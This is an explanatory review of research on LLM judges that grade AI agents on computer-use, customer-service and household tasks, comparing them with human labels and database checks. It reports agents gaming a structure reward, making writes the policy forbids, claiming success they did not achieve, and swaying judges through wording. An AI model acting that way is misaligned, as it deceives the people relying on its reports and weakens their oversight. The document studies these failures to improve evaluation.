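The best evidence for TRACE comes from an experiment in which Kim and Yang trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for reasoning at sufficient length. Accuracy on new problems rose from 74.8% to 77.9%, or to 84.7% when TRACE was added to the reward. TRACE also added 2 points on science questions, which were not part of the training. Rewarding structure seems to help if the model is also rewarded for correct answers.

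The method failed without the reward for correct answers. When trained on TRACE alone, the model cut its reasoning to a single claim with minimal evidence. When trained on TRACE and length, it wrote well-structured reasoning unrelated to the problem.

### Counting "because" and "therefore"

A crude way to score the form of reasoning is to count words such as "because" and "therefore". This would give two points to "The mug is in the sink because mugs belong in sinks, therefore I will go to the sink" and none to "The mug is on the counter. I will pick it up there." TRACE's classifier is less crude because it takes each sentence's function into account.

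Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that such words matter little to the result. On 500 mathematics problems, they suppressed single words after a model's trial answers had agreed. Without "therefore", accuracy went from 92.3% to 91.9% and the reasoning became slightly longer. Without "so", accuracy was 92.4%. The model could evidently draw its conclusions without these words. A developer can just as easily raise their count by telling the agent in its prompt to use the word "because".

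## Judges compared with people on computer-use steps

A judge that reads only an agent's text can't tell whether a mug the agent mentions was really on the counter. Agents that operate a computer click and type as a person would, and the test software saves a screenshot at every step, so a judge can compare what the agent wrote with what was on the screen. People can look at the same screenshots, so researchers can measure how often a judge and a person reach the same verdict.

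*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, uses 67,264 human labels to compare LLM judges with people on computer-use steps. It draws on agents' runs on 305 long desktop tasks, and the runs average 55 steps. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review, made up of a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report and a slide presentation.

### Four questions about every step

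DeepSeek-V4-Pro first split each task into subgoals, 9.2 on average. People then corrected the lists and kept only tasks in which later subgoals depend on earlier ones. Annotators answered four questions about every step, in a fixed order. The guidelines illustrate the questions with a four-subgoal task: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks", and save the file under a new name. The first column of answers below follows that example, and the other two are invented.

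| Question | Clicks "New Slide" and the slide appears | Looks at the new slide again | Searches for a "Save As" option that the program lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 2 (add a slide) | 2 (add a slide) | 4 (save under a new name) |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the step make progress? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | Yes | No | No |

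A subgoal is feasible if the agent could still complete it on this computer by acting sensibly from this point. A missing file or a program bug can make a subgoal infeasible, and the answers on progress and completion must then also be No. Progress requires a visible change. Checking earlier work generally doesn't count unless it reveals something that changes what the agent should do next, so the mug agent's look at the shelf would be progress only in the 5 of 100 runs where the mug had rolled off.

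Annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer also labelled each task before seeing the annotator's answers, and the two agreed closely. Cohen's kappa was 0.987 for the target, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. These figures may slightly overstate agreement, because annotators revised their labels after hearing from the reviewer, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the comparison uses the labels from before or after the revision.

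### Close on completion, far off on feasibility

The judge receives the whole run in one request, including each step's screenshot, reasoning and action, and answers the same four questions. These requests can reach 500 MB, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled them. Wang and colleagues tested three of these models (Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least expensive) at six levels of reasoning effort.

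The judges' scores are macro-F1, averaged here over Yes and No. People called the target feasible 84.7% of the time, so a judge that always answered Yes would agree with them that often but have a macro-F1 of only about 46%. Each answer counts only if the judge got the preceding question right, so the completion score leaves out steps on which the judge was wrong about progress. The last row of the table has no such filter and gives the share of subgoals for which the judge was right about whether the agent ever completed them.

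| | Human reviewer | Sol, maximum effort | Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 98.4% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Feasibility | 91.6% | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| Progress | 94.1% | 74.7% | 69.5% |
| Completion | 97.6% | 94.3% | 67.8% |
| Subgoal's final status | 95.6% | 94.1% | 83.8% |

At maximum effort, Sol nearly matches people on naming the subgoal and comes within 3.3 points of them on completion. It trails them by 30 points on feasibility and 19 points on progress.

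Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A feasible subgoal can look impossible when the option it needs is hidden in an unopened submenu. Their example for progress is a code edit that adds a new function but also introduces a bug. A judge could reasonably answer Yes because the function is now there, or No because the program no longer works properly.

This explains some of the gap, since people also agreed less on these two questions. But it can't explain most of it, because the reviewers faced the same hidden menus and buggy edits and still scored 91.6% and 94.1%.

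A likelier cause is that the judge had much less guidance. The annotators had several pages of rules, including the one about checks and a list of what makes a subgoal infeasible. The published judge prompt gives only the criteria that the subgoal is "feasible, being progressed towards, and completed", and defines none of them. A judge that counts a careful second check as progress would be marked wrong under a rule that wasn't in its prompt. Adding the annotators' definitions to the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

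Wang and colleagues then used Sol at maximum effort to rank agents by the share of tasks on which they completed every feasible subgoal. They took feasibility from the human annotators, which avoids the judge's weakest label. However, they had not checked the judge on this all-or-nothing measure. If a task has nine subgoals and the judge is right about each 94.1% of the time, it will be right about all nine on only 58% of tasks, assuming its errors are independent. The errors probably cluster, and some wouldn't change whether a task counts as complete, so the judge is probably right about task completion more often than that. But the top five agents are within 3 points of one another (74.8% to 77.7%), which is too close to rank them.

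### What more reasoning does

Reasoning helped Sol most on completion, where its score rose from 67.8% to 94.3%. On feasibility, Sol's score fell from 67.5% to 61.9% and Terra's fell from 65.2% to 62.0%, though neither fell steadily as effort increased. Luna's feasibility score was the same at the lowest and highest effort levels.

People marked 15.3% of the targets infeasible. Sol marked 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort, so at maximum effort it could have found at most a third of the infeasible targets. Working backwards from the macro-F1 scores suggests that it found about a fifth of them, compared with about a third without reasoning.

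Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes the judge overestimate feasibility, but they don't test why. One possible reason is that the judge needs to imagine only one route to answer Yes, but has to rule out every route to answer No. A judge that reasons for longer will probably think of another menu the agent could have tried.

The effect of reasoning also varies between models and tasks in other studies. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges are more accurate and less prone to bias when they reason before answering. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising GPT-OSS-120B from minimal to very high effort increased its agreement on which proofs should pass from 72% to 84%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, four times as much reasoning quadrupled the cost and left agreement unchanged at 84%. *PlaylistEval* (2026)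 tested judges on very long videos, where a little reasoning raised accuracy from 51.7% to 59.2% and a lot more raised it only to 59.7%. The judges had difficulty finding the relevant moment, and reasoning more about the wrong footage doesn't help with that.

For computer-use runs, reasoning adds fairly little to the cost of judging, because most of the tokens are input. Judging a task takes about 145,000 input tokens and, with Sol at maximum effort, 12,000 output tokens. At list prices, judging all 305 tasks costs about $250 with Sol at maximum effort (82 cents a task) and $189 without reasoning. Luna at maximum effort costs about $15 (5 cents a task) and gets 91.2% of subgoals right. That is good value for tracking completion, but its progress score is only 52.8%. People spent more than 5,000 hours labeling the tasks, or about 16 hours a task.

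### An agent stopped by a login wall

Wang and colleagues leave infeasible subgoals out of the score, which avoids penalizing an agent for a broken environment but also hides that the user didn't get what they asked for. The Universal Verifier, the judge presented in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), instead gives each run a process score and an outcome verdict. It was developed mainly at Microsoft Research for agents that use websites. The process score, from 0 to 1, is the share of rubric points the agent earned. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

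Suppose a user asks an agent to put a particular lamp in a shopping cart. The agent finds the right lamp, but the shop requires a login and the agent has no password, so it stops and reports the problem. It gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. A single score would mislead either way, because a high one would suggest that the lamp is in the cart and a low one would penalise an agent that did everything right. Training the agent on the low score might teach it to avoid the correct steps or to claim success falsely.

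The process score depends on telling obstacles apart from mistakes. An agent loses points for choosing the wrong product or inventing information, but not for login walls, sold-out products or closed businesses. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because an agent that reports an obstacle and tries nothing else can get full marks, yet agents also lose points for giving up after a single failed attempt.

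The verifier also tries to penalise each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands has the longest surname, then look up his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The agent lost points for the name but not for the net worth, which it looked up correctly for Timberlake. The outcome was still a failure, because the user got the wrong answer.

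Rosset and colleagues have the verifier write the rubric before it sees the run. When a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run, the model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and scores the run with and without those screenshots to expose unsupported claims. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a benchmark by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. Scoring a typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

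### Labels from before and after the verdict

The researchers compared the verifier with two groups of people. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The Browserbase annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. These are the results for outcome:

| Human labels | Accuracy | Kappa | Failures the verifier passed | Successes it failed |
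|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | 81% | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| Browserbase, after seeing the verdict | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| Browserbase, before seeing it | 79% | 0.39 | 5% | 62% |

From the first two rows, Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other (kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 between people). But before the annotators saw the verifier's verdict, their kappa was 0.57 with each other and only 0.39 with the verifier. At that stage they had passed about 28% of the runs (calculated from the error rates), so a judge that failed every run would have been 72% accurate, close to the verifier's 79%.

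The later labels aren't necessarily worse. Of the 34 individual outcome verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Some of these corrections were clearly right. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly and sorted by price, but picked a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had trusted the run because the method looked sound, but later concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step".

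So 0.39 probably understates the verifier's accuracy. The 0.58 figure probably overstates it, because a detailed argument for one verdict can also persuade people who were right the first time. The in-house labels can't resolve this, since the researchers developed the verifier on those 140 runs. A fairer test would show annotators the case for each verdict without saying which one the verifier had chosen.

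The same problem affects the comparison with older judges. Measured against the later Browserbase labels, the WebVoyager judge passed 60% of failures and WebJudge passed 40%, but the annotators had seen only the Universal Verifier's arguments, which gave it an advantage. The verifier still seems much stricter, because it passed only 1% of failures in the in-house set, where the WebVoyager judge passed 45% and WebJudge passed 22%. This strictness is useful to a developer who wants to train on successful runs, because a false success teaches the agent a mistake. It is less useful for estimating a success rate, because the verifier rejects about a third of the runs that people accept.

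### How much fifty cases can show

Most teams check their judges on far fewer cases. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used GPT-5 nano to decide whether a web agent had achieved each subgoal and the whole task. They labelled 50 decisions of each kind by hand and agreed with the judge on 41 subgoals (82%) and 43 final results (86%).

With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy is 69% to 90% on subgoals and 74% to 93% on final results. The judge could therefore be wrong about anywhere from one subgoal in ten to nearly one in three. It appears more accurate on final results, but the difference is only two cases. Estimating a rate of around 85% to within 3 points would take about 540 cases.

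Errors by the subgoal judge also matter more than usual, because its verdicts determine whether the agent moves on, tries again or makes a new plan. If the judge wrongly marks a subgoal complete, the agent continues as if it had reached a state it hasn't.

The final judge's errors affect the comparison of models. Given plans based on human annotations, GPT-5 nano succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. GPT-5 nano judged all three models' runs, including its own. Its 7-point lead over Claude Haiku is smaller than its error rate as a judge, and the check doesn't show whether it judges its own runs more leniently.

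### Narrow questions and visible evidence

Human annotators agree with each other much more on narrow questions. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators who judged whether the process of a whole run was good had a kappa of 0.45, and 0.36 when they scored it against a rubric. Agreement among Wang and colleagues' annotators never fell below 0.847 on questions about a single step. These annotators also had more training and far more time, so the wording of the questions isn't the only difference between the studies.

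Judges agree closely with people on narrow questions. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 sorted the actions of coding agents into fixed categories, and its kappa with three annotators ranged from 0.881 to 0.984 on one benchmark. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge of phone agents agreed with people on 95.7% of rubric criteria (kappa 0.89), although only one person labelled each of the 100 runs.

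A judge needs enough evidence even when the question is narrow. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared two ways of judging phone agents against the same criteria. One judge saw the whole run, while the other saw one screenshot at a time, and a criterion counted as met if any screenshot seemed to meet it. The whole-run judge agreed better with people, with a kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.51 for the single-screenshot judge. It also passed only 79 criteria that people had failed, while the single-screenshot judge passed 188. A judge that sees only a screenshot of a full cart can mistake it for success because it can't see that the agent emptied the cart two steps later.

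*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 931 phone runs with human labels to measure which kinds of evidence help a judge. A simple judge given up to 48 screenshots and the agent's actions reached 90.9% accuracy with the best model and matched or beat more elaborate methods. Going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. Adding the agent's written reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only about 1.6 points, so the agent's account helps little in deciding whether the task succeeded once the judge has a record of what happened.

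The simple judge's success seems to conflict with Rosset and colleagues' finding that their verifier's design matters more than the model it runs on. When they ran the older judges on GPT-5.2, the model their verifier uses, WebVoyager's kappa on the in-house outcomes rose only from 0.31 to 0.43. Both results could hold, because the final screen may make the outcome of a phone task obvious, while a web research task can fail because of one wrong figure in a long answer.

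A judge that grades a plan before the run has to answer a broad question, whether the plan is the best route to the goal, without screenshots showing whether the route works. The most similar question in *OSWorld-Pro* is feasibility, since the judge has to predict what would happen if the agent carried on sensibly. The judge did worst on this label, even though it could see the entire run.

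## A consistent judge that disagrees with the database

LLM judges can come close to human judgments on narrow questions, such as whether a computer-use step completed a subgoal, but developers often want a verdict on a whole run. Customer-service agents are a good test of such verdicts because their work is largely changing database records, which a program can check afterwards. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared judges with the database on 2,160 episodes, each a full conversation between an agent and a simulated customer.

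The episodes come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, 24 times each. A policy document for each domain sets out what the agent may do. In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse.

### Four ways to score a cancelled reservation

In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im scored every episode, including this one, in four ways:

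- **Database score.** A program compares the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's gold answer, which records what a correct run would have done. The episode fails because the reservation is gone.
- **LLM judge.** GPT-4.1 mini reads the customer's situation and the conversation, including the tool calls, and answers pass or fail. It has neither the gold answer nor the policy. It passes the episode.
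- **Judge with policy.** The same model gets the same prompt plus the policy document.
- **Write rule.** A write is a tool call that changes the database. The rule, which uses no model, checks whether the gold answer contains a write and whether the agent made one. Here the agent made a write and the gold answer has none, so the episode fails.

The write rule doesn't check what the agent wrote to the database, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation passes as long as the task called for some change.

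### Repeatable and barely better than chance

Im ran the judge twice on each episode and marked the episode as failed only if both calls judged it a failure. The two calls agreed 98.2% of the time, but the combined verdict matched the database score only 56.2% of the time. The counts, some of which are calculated from the published figures, show how both can be true.

| Comparison | Both pass | Both fail | Differ | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
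|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's first call and second call | 2,026 | 95 | 39 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 0.82 |
| Judge and database score | 1,136 | 78 | 946 | 56.2% | 53.1% | 0.07 |

The judge passed 95.6% of all episodes. Two calls that each passed about 95% of episodes at random would agree 90% of the time, so the 98.2% agreement is less impressive than it looks. A kappa of 0.82 is still high, though, which means that the judge fails largely the same few episodes each time. Most of these are real failures, but the judge misses many more. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the database score failed, and failed only 17 that the database score passed. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the database score 53.4% of the time, less than 3 percentage points below the real judge.

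Taking a majority vote over more runs of the judge would hardly help, since the extra runwould mostly repeat the same verdict. Norman and colleagues found a similar mix of consistency and error on chatbot answers, where a highly repeatable judge was also the most biased by answer position.

One likely cause of the leniency is how agents end conversations. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs from newer agents. In nearly half of the airline and retail failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database. The best of five judge models distinguished these runs from real successes with an AUROC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise that score, while a simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached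 0.83. The three judges Advani checked for this treated confident closing messages as a sign of completion, whether or not the task was complete.

### What people made of 120 episodes

When the judge disagrees with the database, the gold answer could be wrong rather than the judge. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 episodes without seeing the gold answers or any evaluator's verdict. They decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. They worked independently, then met to settle their disagreements.

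The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last two columns are for the task question and give shares of all episodes. The bottom row shows what a judge would score by passing everything.

| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Write decision | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
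| Write rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

On the task question, people mostly sided with the database score. The judge was only 1.6 points better than a baseline that passes everything, and the policy document added less than 4 points. On policy compliance, no evaluator beat that baseline. The two annotators also found that question hard. Their kappa was only 0.31, even after they met to align their criteria and labelled a second time.

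In 11 of the 120 episodes, people confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden write, like the cancelled reservation. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit a length limit, so the judge might have missed something. Given the complete transcripts, it still passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

The write rule caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this was guaranteed because an episode counted as one only if the agent made a write that the task did not expect, which is what the rule flags. A fairer test uses all 53 episodes in which people found the write decision wrong. The write rule caught 24 of them, the database score caught 40, and the GPT-4.1 mini judges caught 6 to 9. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the task called for a write, but the agent got its content or timing wrong. The rule is easy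 to add to a judge wherever developers can say in advance which requests should lead to a write, but it can't replace a check of what the agent wrote.

### A stronger judge becomes too strict

Im repeated the test on the 120 labelled episodes with two stronger judges. GPT-4.1 did about as badly as its smaller version. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, did much better without the policy. It agreed with people on the task question 73.7% of the time and erred about equally often in both directions. It passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes and caught 34 of the 53 wrong write decisions, ten more than the write rule. However, it also failed 11 of the 55 episodes that people had found correct on all three questions, while the rule failed only 2.

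With the policy document, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Im does not establish why, but a similar result in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) suggests a reason. Li had four judges grade τ-bench conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejected 79% of the successful conversations. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points below Claude's according to the database, but 17.8 points above it according to GPT-6 Sol.

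The policy forbids agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o much less often, but violations don't affect the database score. The judge was applying a real rule, but a developer who treated its verdicts as a measure of task success would have chosen the worse agent. τ²-bench has similar gaps. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), both of its policies allow only one tool call at a time, yet about a third of the airline turns with tool calls contained several, and the benchmark does not score this. If GPT-5.6 Sol marked agents down for such habits, its verdicts would have conflicted with the human labels, which were based on whether the conversation ended in compliance with the policy.

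Strong judges can still be useful for comparing agents that differ a lot. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the task, the tool calls and a rubric that put policy and task completion first. The judge's ranking of 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by benchmark score. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

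### How much weight the figures can bear

Eleven forbidden writes are too few to estimate pass rates precisely. Even if the 11 were independent, a judge that passed all of them could have a true pass rate as low as 72%, and Sol's 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from 23% to 83%. Repeated attempts at the same task resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Nearly all the forbidden writes also come from one domain. In the 540 episodes Im ran without safeguards, agents made 58 forbidden writes in airline tasks and 2 in retail tasks.

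The 56.2% applies only to one small model from April 2025, used with one prompt. All the judges and both agents came from OpenAI, and the study does not test whether a judge from another company would be stricter. One of the two annotators was the study's author.

The gold answers are not fully reliable either. By the weighted figures, people thought the agent had handled the task correctly in roughly a quarter of the episodes that the database score failed. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depend on policy wording with more than one defensible reading. For example, one clause forbids changes to basic economy flights and another allows cabin upgrades, but neither specifies whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. The benchmark's next release, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. It permits this workaround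 in one task and refuses it in another.

Cao found no affected tasks in retail, but policy wording is only one source of error. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench's retail domain. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

But faulty gold answers can't explain the judge's leniency. The annotators never saw the gold answers and still found that the judge had wrongly passed 39.9% of the episodes.

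### Steps that reached the judge blank

A judge can also go wrong because the software around it leaves out part of the evidence. Im found this while testing several safeguards, including one in which an LLM checked each write before the agent made it. In one retail episode, the LLM rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because the order's pending status was "not confirmed by the conversation". The status was at character 950 of a tool result, but the software had passed on only the first 800 characters. Most retail tool results were longer than 800 characters. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, and lost evidence may be part of the reason.

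Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, use the term "input assurance" for evidence that a judge received what it needed. They studied software that turns recorded runs into text so that a judge can grade individual steps. Agents often leave the message empty and put their action in a separate field for tool calls. The software copied the messages and the tool results but not that field, so every tool call was missing from the text. Of the 60 steps the judges had to grade, 53 were blank and the other seven had narration without the action.

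For the mug agent, the judge might read "The mug is on the counter, so I will pick it up there" with no sign that the agent picked anything up. If the agent wrote nothing, the judge would have an empty step to grade.

The benchmarks' human annotators had labeled half of the 60 steps as errors and half as correct. Xia and colleagues restored the missing calls and had five judges grade both versions twice. The table shows how many steps each judge called wrong both times when the text ended at the step being graded.

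| Judge | Errors flagged, calls missing (of 30) | Errors flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing (of 30) | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

When a step was blank, Claude Opus 5 usually answered, correctly, that it could not decide. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of the errors but also 23 of the correct steps. A developer who tested it only on known errors would have concluded that the input was fine. Warning a judge about missing evidence may not prevent false alarms. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that received only the goal and the final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, although it was told in its prompt that being unable to verify something is not evidence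 of a fault.

The missing calls also made hindsight seem much more helpful to judges than it was. Xia and colleagues tested whether judges grade a step differently when they can read what happened afterwards. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15 more errors and 2 more correct steps when it could read the later text. With the calls restored, it flagged only 2 more errors and no additional correct steps.

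All the software's checks passed. Each file matched its recorded hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, but the hash had been computed from text that already lacked the tool calls. For the restored version, two separately written programs checked the files against the same list of requirements. Both later accepted a planted tool result that had no matching call.

Xia and colleagues recommend four tests:

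1. Convert a step whose only content is a tool call, and see whether the call appears in the text.
2. Break each requirement on purpose, and see whether the checks notice.
3. Make a check fail, and confirm that nothing from that run reaches the judge.
4. Change a file after it has passed, and confirm that the software refuses to use it.

The controls the researchers added stopped 18 of 19 planted faults, and the remaining one was harmless. The study covers 30 runs in one system, which they chose because they had found the fault there, so it can't show how common such faults are. Shortened input does occur elsewhere. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, trims tool arguments and results in long conversations to fit the judge's input, and its audits did not measure the effect on verdicts. Im measured this effect and found that restoring the full text changed the judge's verdict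 in only 8 of the 120 labelled episodes. Losing the end of a long tool result may have little effect, unlike losing every action, which has a large one.

### From task success to reasoning

Im's judges grade whether the agent accomplished its task, not how well it reasoned. The point about repeatability still fully applies, because it doesn't depend on what the judge grades.

An inaccurate judge of reasoning is also harder to detect. Im could expose the lenient judge because the database provided an independent answer, but no such answer exists for the quality of reasoning. If a judge of reasoning disagreed with the database in 44% of episodes, it might be wrong or it might be finding lucky successes. Someone would have to label the reasoning itself to tell which. The annotators' low agreement on policy compliance, the closest of their three questions to a grade for process, suggests this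 will be difficult.

Different judges can err in opposite directions. On similar customer-service tasks, GPT-4.1 mini was far too lenient and GPT-6 Sol was far too strict, so a developer can't correct a reasoning score by assuming that judges are generous.

Persuasive text may be a bigger problem when judges grade reasoning, because they read more of it and it is what they are grading. In Advani's runs, the agent most prone to false claims of success was a reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges' verdicts on web agents can change with the wording of the agents' reasoning, even when the actions stay the same.

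Missing tool calls would affect some reasoning scores more than others. A judge of plan adherence needs the actions, so blank steps should at least produce odd results that someone might investigate. A specificity score could stay the same, so a reader couldn't tell from it that anything was missing. "The mug is on the counter with a kettle and a plate, so I will pick it up there" is just as specific when the action is missing from the text.

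## Judged plan quality and success on household tasks

A program can check whether the plans a judge rates highly succeed more often, though it can't check the quality of the plans themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks like the one with the mug. One set of plans had a nearly perfect average score but led to success less than half the time.

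### Four ways to plan

A typical ALFWorld task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. Other tasks involve heating, cooling or moving objects, or examining them under a lamp. The agent doesn't know where anything is at the start. It can look around, which returns what it sees and the available actions, or take one of those actions. A program checks whether the agent reached the goal.

Oota and colleagues had two planner models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, attempt all 134 tasks in each of four planning modes. Each mode has its own executor, the software that turns the plan into actions.

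| Mode | How it works | With the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | The agent writes the whole plan first and never revises it | Keeps to its five steps even if the counter is bare |
| Sequential | The agent carries out one step, reads the result and revises the rest if necessary | Adds a step for the cupboard when the counter is bare |
| Hierarchical | The agent splits the task into subgoals, and those into single actions | Splits the task into finding, washing and shelving, then "open cupboard 1" and so on |
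| Search | The agent writes up to four rival plans and tries each in a freshly reset house, and a judge picks the best run | Guesses the counter in one plan, the cupboard in another and the sink in a third |

In a fifth condition, Plan+ReAct, the model chooses a mode and writes a plan, which goes into the prompt of a generic agent. ReAct is a common loop in which an agent reasons, acts and reads the observation. The agent does not have to follow the plan.

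Gemma-4-26B, a small open model, scored the plans from 0 to 3 using a rubric adapted from the Agent GPA framework. Unlike the original judge, it received only the goal, the tools and the initial plan, so the result couldn't influence its scores.

### Higher scores, fewer finished tasks

The table shows averages over two runs of the 134 tasks. The r columns show, for each run, the correlation between a plan's score and whether the task succeeded.

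| Condition | DeepSeek-V4: plan quality | Success | r | Qwen3.6: plan quality | Success | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | −0.031, −0.005 | 2.44 | 56% | 0.045, 0.095 |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | −0.025, −0.061 | 2.66 | 68% | 0.090, −0.040 |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | −0.060, −0.035 | 2.82 | 74% | 0.140, −0.031 |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 0.026, 0.146 | 1.94 | 79% | 0.158, 0.181 |
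| Plan+ReAct | 2.84 | 48% | −0.017, −0.029 | 2.76 | 54% | 0.104, −0.045 |

For both planners, search had the lowest plan quality and the highest success rate. A developer who chose a mode for DeepSeek-V4 by plan quality would pick sequential or Plan+ReAct, and the success rate would be at least 27 points lower than with search. For Qwen3.6, the developer would pick hierarchical, and the success rate would be only 5 points lower.

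Across the five conditions, the correlation between plan quality and success is −0.81 for DeepSeek-V4 and −0.44 for Qwen3.6. Oota and colleagues don't report these correlations, which are calculated from the table and use only five points each. If plan quality and success were unrelated, five points would still give a correlation as strong as −0.81 about one time in ten. Without the search condition, the correlations are −0.64 and +0.50, so the sign for Qwen3.6 depends on that one condition.

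These correlations also don't show that worse plans cause more success, because the conditions differ in executor, number of attempts and plan format. For example, the search prompt calls for a short phrase per candidate, with different guesses about where the object is. The rubric penalizes insufficient detail and unsupported assumptions, so search plans may have lost marks for following the prompt.

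The correlations within each mode avoid most of these problems because they compare plans with the same format, the same executor and a similar number of attempts. None is larger than 0.181, so plan quality accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in success. With 134 tasks, about one correlation in 20 would fall beyond 0.17 in either direction by chance, and one of these 20 does. In ClawTrack, where the judge graded the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, the correlation was 0.466.

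Search's extra attempts and the differences in format could explain why one mode beats another, but not why sequential plans with better scores did no better than other sequential plans. Four explanations remain for the weak link between scores and success within modes: scores that hardly vary, an inaccurate judge, agents that don't follow their plans, and a judge that can't see the house.

### Scores bunched near the top

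A correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies, an effect called range restriction. Suppose plans that score 0, 1, 2 and 3 succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. If a planner produces equally many plans at each score, the correlation (r) between score and success is 0.45. If 84% of its plans score 3 and the other 16% score 2, the average score is 2.84 and r falls to 0.17, even though each extra point still raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

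Seven of the ten averages in the ALFWorld table are above 2.6, so range restriction probably weakened the correlations. But if plan quality matters as much as in the example, range restriction can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations would then cluster around 0.17, and the 16 correlations outside search mode average 0.01.

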